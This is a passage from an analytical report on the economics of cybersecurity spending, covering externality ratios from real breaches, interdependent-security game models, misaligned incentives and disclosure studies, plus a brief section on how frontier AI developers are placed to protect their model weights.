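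A γ of 4 corresponds to the last row of the table above, where the firm spends less than a quarter of what society would want. That figure doesn't fit every firm, because Crosignani and colleagues chose what they describe as the most damaging cyberattack in history, and they note that most attacks don't stop a firm from operating. The losses were concentrated among customers who had few alternative suppliers, so γ depends on how easily others can replace the firm as well as on what happens inside it. Affected customers were also more likely to stop doing business with the supplier. This is a private loss for the supplier, so it has some reason to care about its customers' losses before an attack happens.

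But the study leaves out government agencies, hospitals, and firms in Ukraine, the intended target. Lost profits also don't measure the harm a vaccine shortage does to patients. A ratio of four is therefore high for an ordinary breach but possibly low for NotPetya.

After the Equifax breach, shares in its two main rivals, TransUnion and Experian, fell by more than 18 per cent relative to the market. The Council treats this as a spillover, and part of it surely was, since consumers froze their credit files at all three companies. But investors may also have concluded that the rivals' security was weaker than they had thought. If so, the breach revealed a weakness the rivals already had, and better security at Equifax would only have kept it hidden for longer.

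### Harm to the economy and to national defence

On 1 September 2025 an attack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and found that it had harmed about 5,000 organisations (City AM, *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*). The Treasury minister Lucy Rigby cited official figures showing that the fall in car production after the attack cut September's GDP by 0.17 per cent (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2026).

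The analysts expected more than half of the £1.9 billion to fall on Jaguar Land Rover itself, which puts γ below 1. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* overlooks this split and gives the whole £1.9 billion as the cost to the company, which would make the external loss zero. RUSI also mentions that the government provided a £1.5 billion loan guarantee after the attack. A guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the borrower repays, but they carry some of the risk.

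The ratio can be much higher for infrastructure, at least in modelled attacks. The consultancy KPMG modelled a week-long shutdown of Britain's railways for the government. According to techUK's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*, the shutdown would cost Network Rail, which runs the tracks, about £123 million and delayed passengers £281 million, and would cause up to £1.4 billion in lost output. These figures give a γ of nearly 14, or 2.3 counting only the passengers' losses. No such attack has happened, and the lost-output figure is an upper estimate.

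The same caution applies to the US figures for electricity. The Council cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which an attack on the power grid costs the US economy between $243 billion and $1 trillion. The blackout of August 2003, caused by a programming error, lasted two days in most places and cost an estimated $6 billion.

Harm to national defence is even harder to put into the formula. A Chinese national, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in 2016 to stealing data on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin developed for the United States and its allies. Frank Kendall, then an under secretary at the Defense Department, said that such thefts could save an adversary time and money on its own designs. The Council notes that the United States had spent $350 billion developing and building the aircraft by 2017. The United States still had the aircraft and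 the designs after the theft, so that figure doesn't measure the loss to Lockheed or the country. The country lost some of its military lead, which the Council doesn't try to price.

### Official estimates

In 2018 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity had cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or 0.31 to 0.58 per cent of GDP. The lower figure includes $37.2 billion in direct losses to listed US firms. The Council calculated this by multiplying their total market value of $26.6 trillion by a 13.85 per cent yearly chance of a serious data breach and an average 1.01 per cent fall in market value after a breach. It then added $9.2 billion for spillovers to economically linked firms, and smaller amounts for private companies, government and individuals.

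Spillovers of $9.2 billion on direct losses of $37.2 billion imply a γ of about 0.25. In the worked example, that would raise society's best budget to only about $79,000. But the Council derived this ratio from earlier research on share prices rather than observing it in actual breaches. That research found that, on average, a firm has close economic links to 0.8 other firms, and a 1 per cent fall in its shares brings a 0.32 per cent fall in theirs. The Council multiplied these figures to get roughly a quarter, then applied that ratio to cyberattacks in general.

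The estimate also omits most of the harm to customers. Its $1.5 billion for individuals is based on reports of romance scams and similar frauds, scaled up because most victims don't report them. It excludes losses to people whose data attackers stole from a company. A γ of 0.25 is therefore a rough guess about harm to linked firms that leaves out customers and national defence.

The higher total of $109 billion depends on another bold assumption, that firms disclose only about 3 per cent of incidents. The Council inferred this rate from the 2010 attack on Google, whose perpetrators also hacked 34 other large companies, only one of which said so publicly. It then scaled the 34 incidents reported in 2016 up to 1,156. This extrapolation from a single episode accounts for nearly half of the higher total.

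The British government published five new studies in November 2025, alongside a bill on cyber security. MLex's *Cyberattacks cost UK £14.7bn per year, research published with bill shows* (2025) reports a headline figure of £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of GDP, and says a significant attack costs the business almost £195,000 on average. γ can't be calculated from either number, because neither separates what breached firms lose from what their breaches cost others. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* warns against adding the five studies together, since they use different methods and cover different kinds of harm.

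One of the five studies, KPMG's *The economic impact on consumers of cyber attacks* (2025), directly examines losses to people outside the breached firm. DIGIT reports that KPMG estimated losses of £5.5 million to £231 million from a three-day outage of online banking, and £2.8 million to £197 million from a single day without video streaming. Another study, by Frontier Economics, examines whether it is feasible to model the link between data breaches and fraud. Without such a model, nobody can say how much of the harm to customers a firm would prevent by spending more.

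## When one firm's security depends on another's

A breached firm can impose losses on others, but it can also be breached because of another firm's weak security. In the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, the intruders entered through Fazio Mechanical Services, a small heating contractor with access to Target's network. Part of Target's risk therefore depended on Fazio's security budget. Economists call it interdependent security when one firm's risk depends on what other firms spend. This often leads firms to spend too little, but it can also lead them to spend too much.

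### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian 2004) distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts can combine, using the defence of a city as an example. If the city has one wall whose strength comes from the work of all the builders together, security depends on total effort. If the enemy will climb over the lowest point of the wall, security depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, security depends on the best shot. On computer networks, security depends roughly on total effort when firms all search the same shared program for flaws, and on the weakest link when an attacker can enter the network through any member.

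Suppose firms A and B share a system, and a breach would cost A $640,000 and B $360,000. The chance of a breach is 1/(1 + x), where x is the spending that counts, in units of $10,000. On its own, A would spend $70,000 and B $50,000. The table shows the stable outcomes, in which neither firm can gain by changing its budget alone (Nash equilibria).

| Security depends on | What the firms spend | Best for the two together |
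|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A $70,000, B nothing | $90,000 in total |
| Weakest link | The same amount each, at most $50,000 | About $61,000 each |
| Best shot | A $70,000 and B nothing, or B $50,000 and A nothing | $90,000 by one firm |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, B free-rides on A. Once A has spent $70,000, another dollar would save B only 56 cents, so B spends nothing, even though that dollar would save the two firms $1.56 together. In general, the firm with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the spending, and the others free-ride. The outcome can be worse if A can commit first. A can then refuse to spend anything, leaving B to spend $50,000, and A is better off because it saves its whole budget.

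In a weakest-link system, no firm can free-ride, because a firm that cuts its spending lowers its own protection. The firm with the least to gain from security sets the level for everyone. If firm A wants to spend $70,000 and firm B only $50,000, anything A spends beyond $50,000 is wasted. It is also stable for both firms to spend the same lower amount, even zero, but Varian expects them to settle on the highest stable level because both prefer it. If the firms are identical, that level is also best for the group.

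Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the same firm doing the work in both cases. But the example has a second stable outcome, in which B pays and A free-rides. Because A can't top up B's effort, it would have to spend the full $70,000 to improve on it, which isn't worthwhile.

If firms' security costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include a firm with very low costs, which helps when security depends on total effort, and one with very high costs, which hurts when security depends on the weakest link. For total-effort systems, Varian recommends fining the firm that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, with the fine equal to the other firms' losses. For weakest-link systems, he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only firms that fall short of it pay.

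### The Kunreuther-Heal game

Even identical firms can get stuck with too little security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still exposed to bags from airlines that don't.

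In the game, each of two firms either invests in protection or doesn't. An unprotected firm suffers a direct breach with probability p. Protection costs c and removes that risk, but it can't stop a breach that arrives from the other firm, which happens with probability q if that firm is unprotected. A breach costs L, and a second breach does no further damage. If p = 0.1, q = 0.3, L = 1,000 and c = 80, firm A's expected costs are as follows, and firm B's are the same with the roles reversed.

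| | B invests | B doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | 80 | 380 |
| A doesn't invest | 100 | 370 |

If B invests, A saves pL = 100 by spending 80, so A invests too. If B doesn't invest, neither does A, because spending 80 would save it only p(1 − q)L = 70. In the other 30 per cent of cases, a breach would reach A through B anyway. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although each firm's cost is 370 when neither invests and only 80 when both do.

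Each firm is judging its own interest correctly, because investing alone would raise its expected cost from 370 to 380. It would invest if it were confident that the other firm would too. An industry association might provide that confidence by barring its members from doing business with unprotected firms. A fine of just over 10 for not investing would also lead both firms to invest, so neither would end up paying it.

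If protection costs between 100 and 370, a firm won't invest even if it is confident that the other will. At a cost of 150, both firms would still be much better off if both invested, but each would rather not invest, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm can rely on the other's promise to invest, because breaking it saves 50. The fine now has to exceed 80 to make investing the better choice whatever the other firm does. If protection costs less than 70, both firms invest without a promise or a fine.

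For computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that q can't exceed p, since a computer has to catch an infection before it can pass it on. But an infected computer can harm every other computer on the network, whereas a bomb explodes only once. When none of the other n − 1 firms is protected, investing saves a firm p(1 − q)^(n − 1)L. With p = 0.1, q = 0.05 and L = 1,000, the saving is 95 in a network of two firms and 38 in a network of twenty, and it approaches zero as the network grows. If protection costs 80, two firms would always invest, but twenty could all stay unprotected.

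The firms can escape this outcome if somebody persuades fifteen of the twenty to invest. Each of the other five then faces only four unprotected partners and, by the same arithmetic, saves about 81 by investing, so it will invest out of self-interest. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, following the economist Thomas Schelling.

This argument assumes that a firm can't protect itself against its partners. Kunreuther and Heal note that one airline, El Al, did screen transferred bags. *Dangerous Games*, a review of the theory by Fedele and Roner (2020), describes a model by Riordan in which firms underspend less when their own protection works better against contagion. A firm that could restrict what its contractors' logins can reach therefore has less excuse for underspending.

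### When protection sends attackers elsewhere

In the cases so far, one firm's protection has helped the others. Kunreuther and Heal also discuss burglar alarms, which can make neighbours less safe. On a hypothetical street of ten identical houses, a burglar picks one at random, steals goods worth 1,000 and avoids any house with a visible alarm. Each household expects to lose 100, so nobody pays 150 for an alarm. Then an insurer makes four households install one. The burglar now chooses among the remaining six, each of which expects to lose 167 and so buys an alarm too. Together, the ten households have spent 1,500 to prevent a loss of 1,000.

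The result depends on the burglar seeing the alarms. Kunreuther and Heal contrast visible alarms with LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it makes stealing any car riskier. Ayres and Levitt found that the owners who paid for LoJack received less than 10 per cent of its total benefit to society.

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models how one firm's security spending can both protect other firms and divert attackers to them. Each firm on a network chooses the probability that it is immune to an infection, and higher immunity costs more. The infection starts at one firm and spreads along the network's links to any firm that isn't immune. If the starting point is random and all firms occupy equivalent positions, they spend too little, because each ignores the infections it would pass on. In another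 version of the model, an attacker observes every firm's security and starts the infection where it will reach the most firms. A firm that invests more then also pushes the attacker towards the others, which respond by investing more.

In one example with two linked firms, the best immunity level for the pair is 0.63, but the firms choose 0.66. With the same costs and random attacks, they would choose about 0.59. A change in the attacker's behaviour can therefore turn underspending into overspending, although the excess here is small. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that if precise aiming is difficult enough for the attacker, attacks spread almost evenly across firms and underspending returns.

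A firm can overspend on its own defences while neglecting security it could share. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, which may be a moderately protected bank rather than a poorly protected shop. Each firm spends too much trying not to be that target. Firms also spend too little on pooling their warning signs to detect attacks that no single firm would recognise. The paper derives the overspending from the attacker's choice of target, but argues for the underspending only by analogy.

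These models also assume a fixed number of attackers. In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017) instead let attackers join or leave depending on whether crime is profitable. When one firm improves its defences, the average attack earns less, some attackers quit, and every other firm becomes safer. Firms ignore that benefit to others, so they spend too little. Massacci and colleagues accept that burglars rarely change careers, but argue that people who write malicious software can easily move to legitimate work. If they are right, a burglar alarm that merely sends burglars to another house is a poor analogy for cyber defences, at least once criminals have had time to respond.

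### Technical and market externalities

Fedele and Roner sort the models by how firms affect one another. A technical externality arises when firms share a network and one firm's spending makes the others safer. A market externality arises when firms compete for customers, and customers leave a breached firm for its rivals. In their own model, technical externalities lead to underspending and market externalities to overspending.

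For technical externalities, the chance that a firm suffers a breach is 1/(1 + its own spending + e × the others' spending), where e runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as good as its own). If a breach costs 100 and e is 0.5, the model gives these results:

| Firms on the network | Each firm spends | Best for the group | Each firm's chance of a breach | Chance at the group's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
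| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 10% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10% | 4.3% |

Each firm cuts its spending as the network grows, but its chance of a breach stays at 10 per cent because the others' spending makes up the difference. A firm with a small budget on a large network can therefore be as safe as it would be alone. But the ten firms miss out on extra safety that they could have bought cheaply if each had counted the benefit to the others.

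In an example of market externalities, two rivals share a market worth 64 and have separate computer systems. If only one is breached, the other takes its customers. Each firm then spends about 5.1 on security, although the pair would do best if each spent 3. They overspend because each is partly paying for the chance to win the other's customers, which doesn't benefit the pair as a whole.

This calculation includes only the firms' profits. Garcia and Horowitz, who started this line of research in 2007, also considered consumers, and found that firms spend too little if consumers have enough at stake. Firms that spend more than is best for the industry can therefore still spend too little for society, especially where the externality ratio is high.

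When connected firms also compete, the result depends on which externality is stronger. In Fedele and Roner's model, firms tend to overspend when e is low and underspend when it is high. In *Cybersecurity and financial stability*, Anand, Duley and Gai (2022) find a similar tension among banks that share a digital supplier, even when the banks don't compete for customers. An attacker can use one bank's access to disrupt the service for all of them, so each bank is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. But an outage can make depositors rush to withdraw their money. If that danger is great enough, banks spend more on protecting the shared service than is best for them as a group.

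Competition for users can also change who gets attacked. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models two rival platforms that become more useful as more people join them. When one platform raises its security, the other has reason to raise its own. Better security attracts users, but a larger platform also attracts more hackers, whatever its defences.

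Nearly all of this is theory. Fedele and Roner say the empirical research is at an early stage, probably because data are scarce. The models show which conditions would produce too much or too little spending, but not how common those conditions are.

### Attackers who want one company's secrets

Displacement matters when the attacker would accept a different victim. A criminal looking for payment card numbers can get them from many retailers, so one retailer's defences may well send the criminal to another. A government that wants a particular company's designs can get them only from a company that has them. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if attackers choose firms for their characteristics and not for their security, the results are very similar to those for random attacks. The argument that firms overspend is then much weaker, but the danger of a breach through a contractor or supplier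 remains.

Massacci and colleagues' argument that attackers quit when crime is no longer profitable also fits states poorly, because states don't need to make a profit. The paper's model excludes persistent, targeted attacks because governments usually treat them as a matter of national security.

How much one frontier AI developer's security affects another's depends on what the state wants to steal. If any frontier model would do, the state can steal from whichever developer is easiest to breach, so one developer's defences may shift the attack to another. If it wants a particular developer's model, the contest is closer to the one between a single attacker and a single defender that Varian sketches at the end of *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In that contest, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of the cost of effort to the value of winning. If the attacker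 has the lower ratio, the defender has to spend as much as it can, and the attack continues anyway.

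## Misaligned incentives and security that buyers cannot see

The heating contractor whose login let intruders into Target's network could have prevented the breach, but others bore most of the loss. Economists call incentives misaligned when the party that controls a risk doesn't bear the consequences. In principle, the party that does bear them could reward the other for taking care, through a higher price or a contract. That is difficult in security because the party offering the reward usually can't see how much care the other takes.

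### Who pays for a mistake

Cash machine fraud is the classic example of misaligned incentives. American banks usually had to pay for the fraud, while British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss. British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore explain this as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Staff at British banks knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy and careless.

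The banks that dismissed complaints probably also learned less from their mistakes, because a bank that has to investigate every complaint finds out where its system fails. A large security budget therefore doesn't prove that a firm is taking care.

Moore (2010), in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, finds the same pattern elsewhere. Hospital directors and insurers, who choose medical records systems, care more about costs and accounts than about patients' privacy. Banks encouraged customers to bank online because it saved a great deal on branches, even though attackers regularly exploited the websites. Keeping customers offline would have prevented online fraud, but Moore thinks the extra cost of branch banking would have exceeded the fraud losses. The problem is that the party weighing convenience against risk is often not the one that loses when an attack succeeds.

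Legal theorists recommend placing liability on whoever can best manage the risk. For a badly designed cash machine, that is clearly the bank. It is less clear when a customer writes the PIN on the card, since a guaranteed refund could make customers careless.

### Why software makers ship early

Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, partly because other companies write programs for the most popular system. The first product to gain a large following can therefore win most of the market, and each month spent on security testing gives rivals more time to get there first. Anderson and Moore call the attitude of "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

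Suppose that three months of testing would lower a company's chance of winning a $500 million market by 10 percentage points. The delay would cost it $50 million on average. If the flaws that testing would catch would cost the company $5 million in repairs and its users $30 million, it will ship now. But most of the $50 million would go to a rival, so it is not a loss to society. Users would be better off with the delay unless they needed the product urgently, but a company that delayed on its own would expect to earn less.

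A company building a platform, such as an operating system, has another reason to neglect security. It needs outside programmers to write for the platform, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson and Moore say that such companies commonly ignore security while they are gaining users, then add too much once they have captured the market, in forms that make it hard for customers to leave.

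Publicizing flaws can shift some of the cost back to the software maker. Anderson and Moore cite research by Arora and colleagues, who found that makers fixed flaws faster after someone disclosed them publicly. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time.

### The market for lemons

Users who suffer from insecure software may still not pay more for a safer product, because they can't tell which products are safer. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would offer about $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to about $1,000, and those who would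 have paid $2,000 for a good car can't get one.

Anderson applied this argument to software in 2001. Any company can call its product secure, and buyers can't check the claim, so they won't pay extra for it. A company that spends more on security than its rivals therefore has higher costs but can't charge a higher price.

The seller of a lemon knows that the car is bad, but Anderson and Moore point out that software makers often don't know how secure their own products are. Honesty alone wouldn't solve that problem, since somebody also has to measure the security. One proposal is to let researchers sell the flaws they find. If a flaw in one product costs far more than a flaw in another, the first product is probably harder to break into. By 2006 two firms, iDefense and Tipping Point, were buying flaws, but they didn't publish their prices.

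The lemons argument explains why buyers get poor protection, but it doesn't show that they spend too little in total. Moore says that bad information probably leads society to buy the wrong defences, and that total spending could be too low or too high. A company that can't tell good products from bad may spend a lot on ones that don't work.

### The Bank of Canada model

Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada working paper, model what happens when clients can't see how well a firm protects them. The firms hold assets for clients, as banks and cryptocurrency exchanges do. Events run in this order:

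1. An attacker chooses a type of attack, which determines the share ℓ of any loss that falls on clients. Stealing clients' money puts ℓ near 1, and shutting down the firm's own systems puts it near 0.
2. Each firm chooses its security spending s and the fee it charges.
3. Clients see the fee but not the spending, and choose a firm.
4. The attacker, who can see the spending, chooses how much effort a to make. The attack succeeds with probability a/(a + s).

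Suppose that a firm holds $100 million of assets at risk, that a successful attacker keeps everything, and that a unit of security costs as much as a unit of attacking effort. The attacker adds effort until another dollar of it brings in only a dollar. The chance of success is then 1 − √(s/100), with s in millions of dollars. A firm that considers only its own share of the loss spends 25(1 − ℓ)² million. The model gives these results:

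| | Share of loss on clients | Security spending | Chance that the attack succeeds | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients can't see spending | 100% | $0 | 100% | $100 million |
| Firms can also buy a rating | 50% | $6.25 million | 75% | $81.25 million |
| Clients can see spending | Any | $25 million | 50% | $75 million |

When clients cannot see what a firm spends on security, the attacker chooses an attack that hurts only clients. A firm that wanted to protect them would have to charge a higher fee, but clients would have no reason to believe it spent the money on security. Competition drives both the fee and security spending to zero, even though clients would pay for protection they could see.

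In the second row, firms can pay an outside company, such as BitSight or UpGuard, to rate their security, which raises the cost of security by a third. The attacker doesn't want firms to advertise good security, so it switches to attacks that put half the loss on the firm. The firm then protects itself just well enough that a rating isn't worth buying. No firm buys a rating, but everyone is safer because ratings are available.

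Ahnert and colleagues find two rules that would raise spending to the level in the last row. A regulator can set a public minimum, here $25 million, or make firms repay everything their clients lose. To set the minimum, the regulator has to know the right amount. Liability leaves that calculation to the firm, but it works only if clients can trace their losses to the breach and the firm can afford to pay.

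In practice, firms may pay much less compensation than full liability would require. After the 2017 breach at Equifax, $425 million of the company's $575 million penalty went towards a settlement with consumers, or about $2.89 for each of the 147 million people affected. Ahnert and colleagues compare this with the $1,038 that identity theft cost the average victim that year. But most people whose data is stolen don't become victims of identity theft. If about one in 360 of the people affected did, the settlement would have covered their losses, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much liability Equifax avoided.

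The result that firms spend nothing is an extreme case, because the model ends after one attack. A breached firm never loses future customers, and clients can't learn from a firm's record. "Spending" in the model means spending on protection that works, so British banks' expensive but careless security doesn't contradict the result. The two rules, the $25 million minimum and full liability to clients, account only for clients' losses. If a breach also harms people who have no dealings with the firm, that external loss remains, and neither rule is enough.

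### Managers and the breach that didn't happen

A firm's managers may also act against its owners' interests. In the first section's example, spending $30,000 a year on security lowers a firm's yearly chance of a breach from 10 to 4 per cent and leaves its owners $90,000 a year better off on average. A manager who runs the firm for three years and spends the money has an 88 per cent chance of avoiding a breach in that time. If the manager spends nothing, the chance is still 73 per cent, and the accounts show a saving of $30,000 every year.

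Owners who see only the accounts and the absence of a breach will usually think that a manager who spent little on security did better than one who spent more. The manager who spent more can't point to the breaches this prevented, because nobody knows which they were. A manager whose bonus depends on growth has even less reason to delay a product or move engineers off it to work on security. The resulting underspending is bad for the firm itself, and it would occur even if breaches harmed nobody outside the firm.

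Moore describes a similar conflict in companies that run infrastructure. Connecting control systems to the internet saves money that managers can measure within the year, while the added vulnerability may not matter for a long time. Managers can also hide failures. Ahnert and colleagues cite research by Amir and others, who found that firms under-report attacks because managers would rather withhold bad news and investors can seldom discover it themselves. These are good reasons to expect neglect, but we can't infer from them how much managers actually cut security.

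### Does disclosure help?

A firm could make its security easier to see by publishing what it does. Havakhor, Rahman and Zhang (2026), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital*, tested whether investors reward such disclosure. They searched the annual reports of 1,933 listed US firms from 2006 to 2018 for statements about security investments, and found at least one such statement at 814 firms. They compared the firms' cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, in the 30 days after each report.

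Firms that disclose may differ from other firms in many ways, so Havakhor and colleagues used letters in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, questions a firm's filings. A firm that receives one tends to disclose more, but investors don't learn of the letter until the review is over. Differences in disclosure caused by these letters are therefore less likely to reflect something investors already knew about the firm.

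Firms that disclosed had an estimated 7.6 per cent lower cost of capital, a reduction of about 0.6 percentage points on an average of 8.5 per cent. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. A separate comparison of 574 first-time disclosers with similar firms also found a reduction. But the 7.6 per cent figure relies on a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, which is too large for the paper's reported cost of capital range of 6.5 to 11.8 per cent. Values in that range with an average of 8.5 per cent can't have a standard deviation above about 2.6 points. If the reported range is right, the reduction is at most about 3 per cent.

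Investors responded more when a statement differed from those of other firms in the industry, and when the firm had installed more security technology. Firms that described only their risks gained nothing. Security technology alone didn't bring a significant reduction when the firm didn't disclose its investments, so investors are unlikely to reward a manager who improves security quietly. Rewarding disclosure still solves only part of the problem, because lenders and shareholders care about losses that reach the firm.

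Many disclosures are too vague to help. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) examines the annual reports of 61 listed US firms that had suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Only 18 per cent had named ransomware as a risk beforehand. Afterwards, 31 per cent called the damage "immaterial", but among the 14 firms that gave a figure, the losses described as immaterial were not significantly smaller than the others.

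In 2023 the SEC began requiring firms to describe in their annual reports how they manage security risks and who oversees the work. Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied 3,440 of the first such sections, which appeared in 2024 and averaged 739 words. Most of the content was new rather than moved from elsewhere in the report. But firms that had suffered attacks didn't write more than others or give more detail, and firms with more exposure to lawsuits wrote less.

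To test whether investors reacted, Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured share prices and trading over three days around the filing of 1,204 reports that didn't coincide with earnings announcements. Neither differed measurably when the sections were longer, more specific or less repetitive. Investors may have learned the important facts earlier, or may have found the sections uninformative. The test only compares sections with each other, so it can't show whether the rule as a whole made investors better informed.

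The two studies are compatible. A firm that described its security investments stood out when disclosure was voluntary, but once every firm has to write about its procedures, careful and careless firms can produce much the same text. Vagueness may even be sensible, since a detailed account of a firm's defences would also help attackers. Investors, however, can't tell whether a vague firm is being cautious or neglecting its security.

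Investors do react to breaches. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a University of Washington thesis, finds that the same SEC rule made reports of incidents timelier and more informative. Share prices respond more strongly to these reports than to other news of breaches, even after allowing for how serious the incident was. But this may not improve security. Ahnert and colleagues cite a study by Curti and others, who found that laws requiring firms to announce data breaches did not improve it.

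### AI developers

A frontier AI developer owns the model weights it guards, whereas a bank guards its clients' money. In the Bank of Canada model, a firm protects itself against losses that fall on it even when nobody can see its spending, and a developer has that reason to protect its weights. Hidden spending is more of a problem for customers' data, because customers can't inspect the developer's defences and have little to go on beyond its published statements. Customers would also have little reason to pay for protecting the weights even if they could see that protection, since the service keeps working after a theft. Investors do have a reason to care, but they can't easily check the defences either, and they have no financial reason to count losses that fall on outsiders. The pressure to ship early applies wherever developers expect the first good product to win the most users. The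 managers' problem may be worse than in an ordinary firm, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so a successful theft can look the same from inside the company as no theft.

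## What firms spend and how they decide

Real firms seldom compare the price of security with the losses it would prevent, although the models described so far assume that they do. Most base their decisions on the law, published checklists and what other firms do, and many add protection only after an attack.

### Budgets and budget shares

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveys security spending every year. The latest edition, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), covers 1,080 organisations in sectors that EU law classes as highly critical, such as energy, banking and health. Large enterprises make up 83 per cent of the sample. The median organisation spent €1.5 million on security in 2024, and security took 9 per cent of IT budgets. The previous edition, *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024), also reported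 a 9 per cent share, up 1.9 percentage points from 2022.

A share of nine per cent does not by itself show that firms spend too little. In the Gordon-Loeb model's worked example, the firm does best to spend $60,000 on security. That is 10 per cent of a $600,000 IT budget but 1 per cent of a $6 million one, and the firm is equally safe either way. The share can also fall while security stays the same. Philippou and colleagues found that security staff had dropped to 10.6 per cent of IT staff, the lowest proportion ENISA has recorded, largely because IT teams had grown faster.

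Security budgets are also hard to define. Weishäupl, Yasasin and Schryen found in *Information Security Investments* (2018) that firms barely separate security from other IT spending, since IT departments manage tools such as firewalls. In *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang describe a security chief who couldn't estimate the budget because the firm treated security as part of doing business. A generous budget can also buy poor protection, as it did at the British banks that were careless about cash machine fraud.

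### How managers set priorities

Moore and colleagues interviewed 40 executives, 31 of them in the United States. Most were heads of information security at large firms. Very few used a numerical return on investment to decide what to buy. One avoided telling the board that there was a 20 per cent chance of a $20 million breach in five years, believing that such arguments don't persuade executives. Yet the Gordon-Loeb model uses just these two numbers to calculate an expected loss, in this case $4 million. A retailer's security chief made such estimates for stolen customer records, but thought they made no sense for a decision about encryption.

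Moore and colleagues suggest that skipping the calculation may be a sign of sophistication, because the old calculations relied on fudged numbers that pleased management but didn't guide decisions. In the worked example, halving one uncertain parameter cut the best budget by more than half, so a precise answer based on guesses could easily be worse than a rough judgement.

When asked to rank how they set priorities, the executives most often chose industry best practices and frameworks. A framework is a structured list of risks and safeguards, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards institute. It helps a security chief explain a request to people who don't understand the technology, but it doesn't measure how much risk a given purchase removes. One team often ignored the top ten risks from its framework and worked on the eleventh, which it considered the most important. Its security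 chief eventually wondered why they were putting so much effort into the framework.

"What peers are doing" came last in the same ranking. But best practice is largely a summary of what peers do, and the executives called feedback from peers the most valuable information when choosing between products. Shao, Siponen and Liu found more open imitation among Finnish security managers in 2020. Gandal, Moore and colleagues cite that study in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023) as evidence of herding, in which managers follow others instead of judging for themselves. Imitation saves research, and a choice that everyone else made is easier to defend after a breach. It can lead to overspending as easily as underspending, depending on whom the managers copy. Because many firms may have copied one firm's guess, similar budgets across an industry are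 weak evidence that the budgets are right.

The law has a stronger influence. When Philippou and colleagues asked organisations to name up to three main drivers of their security investment, 70 per cent named compliance with regulations. Compliance and "perceived risk reduction" were also the most common answers in Moore and colleagues' interviews. Weishäupl and colleagues, who spoke to seven consulting firms and five other firms in Europe in February 2016, report that the law was the only reason many firms invested in security. Some interviewees added that the legal minimum tends to be lower than the protection a firm needs, though consultants who sell security advice have a commercial interest in that view.

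A firm that spends only what the law requires would presumably spend less without the law. This is consistent with the theory that firms ignore losses to outsiders, but a firm that misjudges its own risk could behave the same way, and these surveys can't distinguish the two explanations. One consultant told Weishäupl and colleagues that chief executives of large firms want profit this year because they may soon be replaced, while the benefits of security are long-term. This supports the idea that managers neglect security at their owners' expense, though it is one person's account.

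Compliance can also use up effort that could have gone into security. A US federal security chief told Moore and colleagues about a yearly audit that began in January and ended with a report in November. By the next January, the inspectors were asking about progress on the weaknesses they had found. ENISA's respondents were more positive, with 41 per cent saying that their security investment had strengthened risk management and 35 per cent that it had made detection faster or more accurate. Still, 30 per cent had not tested or assessed their security in the past year, and 28 per cent took more than three months to fix critical flaws. Organisations in highly critical sectors can evidently spend to comply and still leave basic work undone.

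### Money or staff

The British government surveyed businesses between August and December 2025 for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). According to techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 72 per cent of businesses called security a high priority for senior management. But a firm can call security a high priority without giving its security chief the money they ask for.

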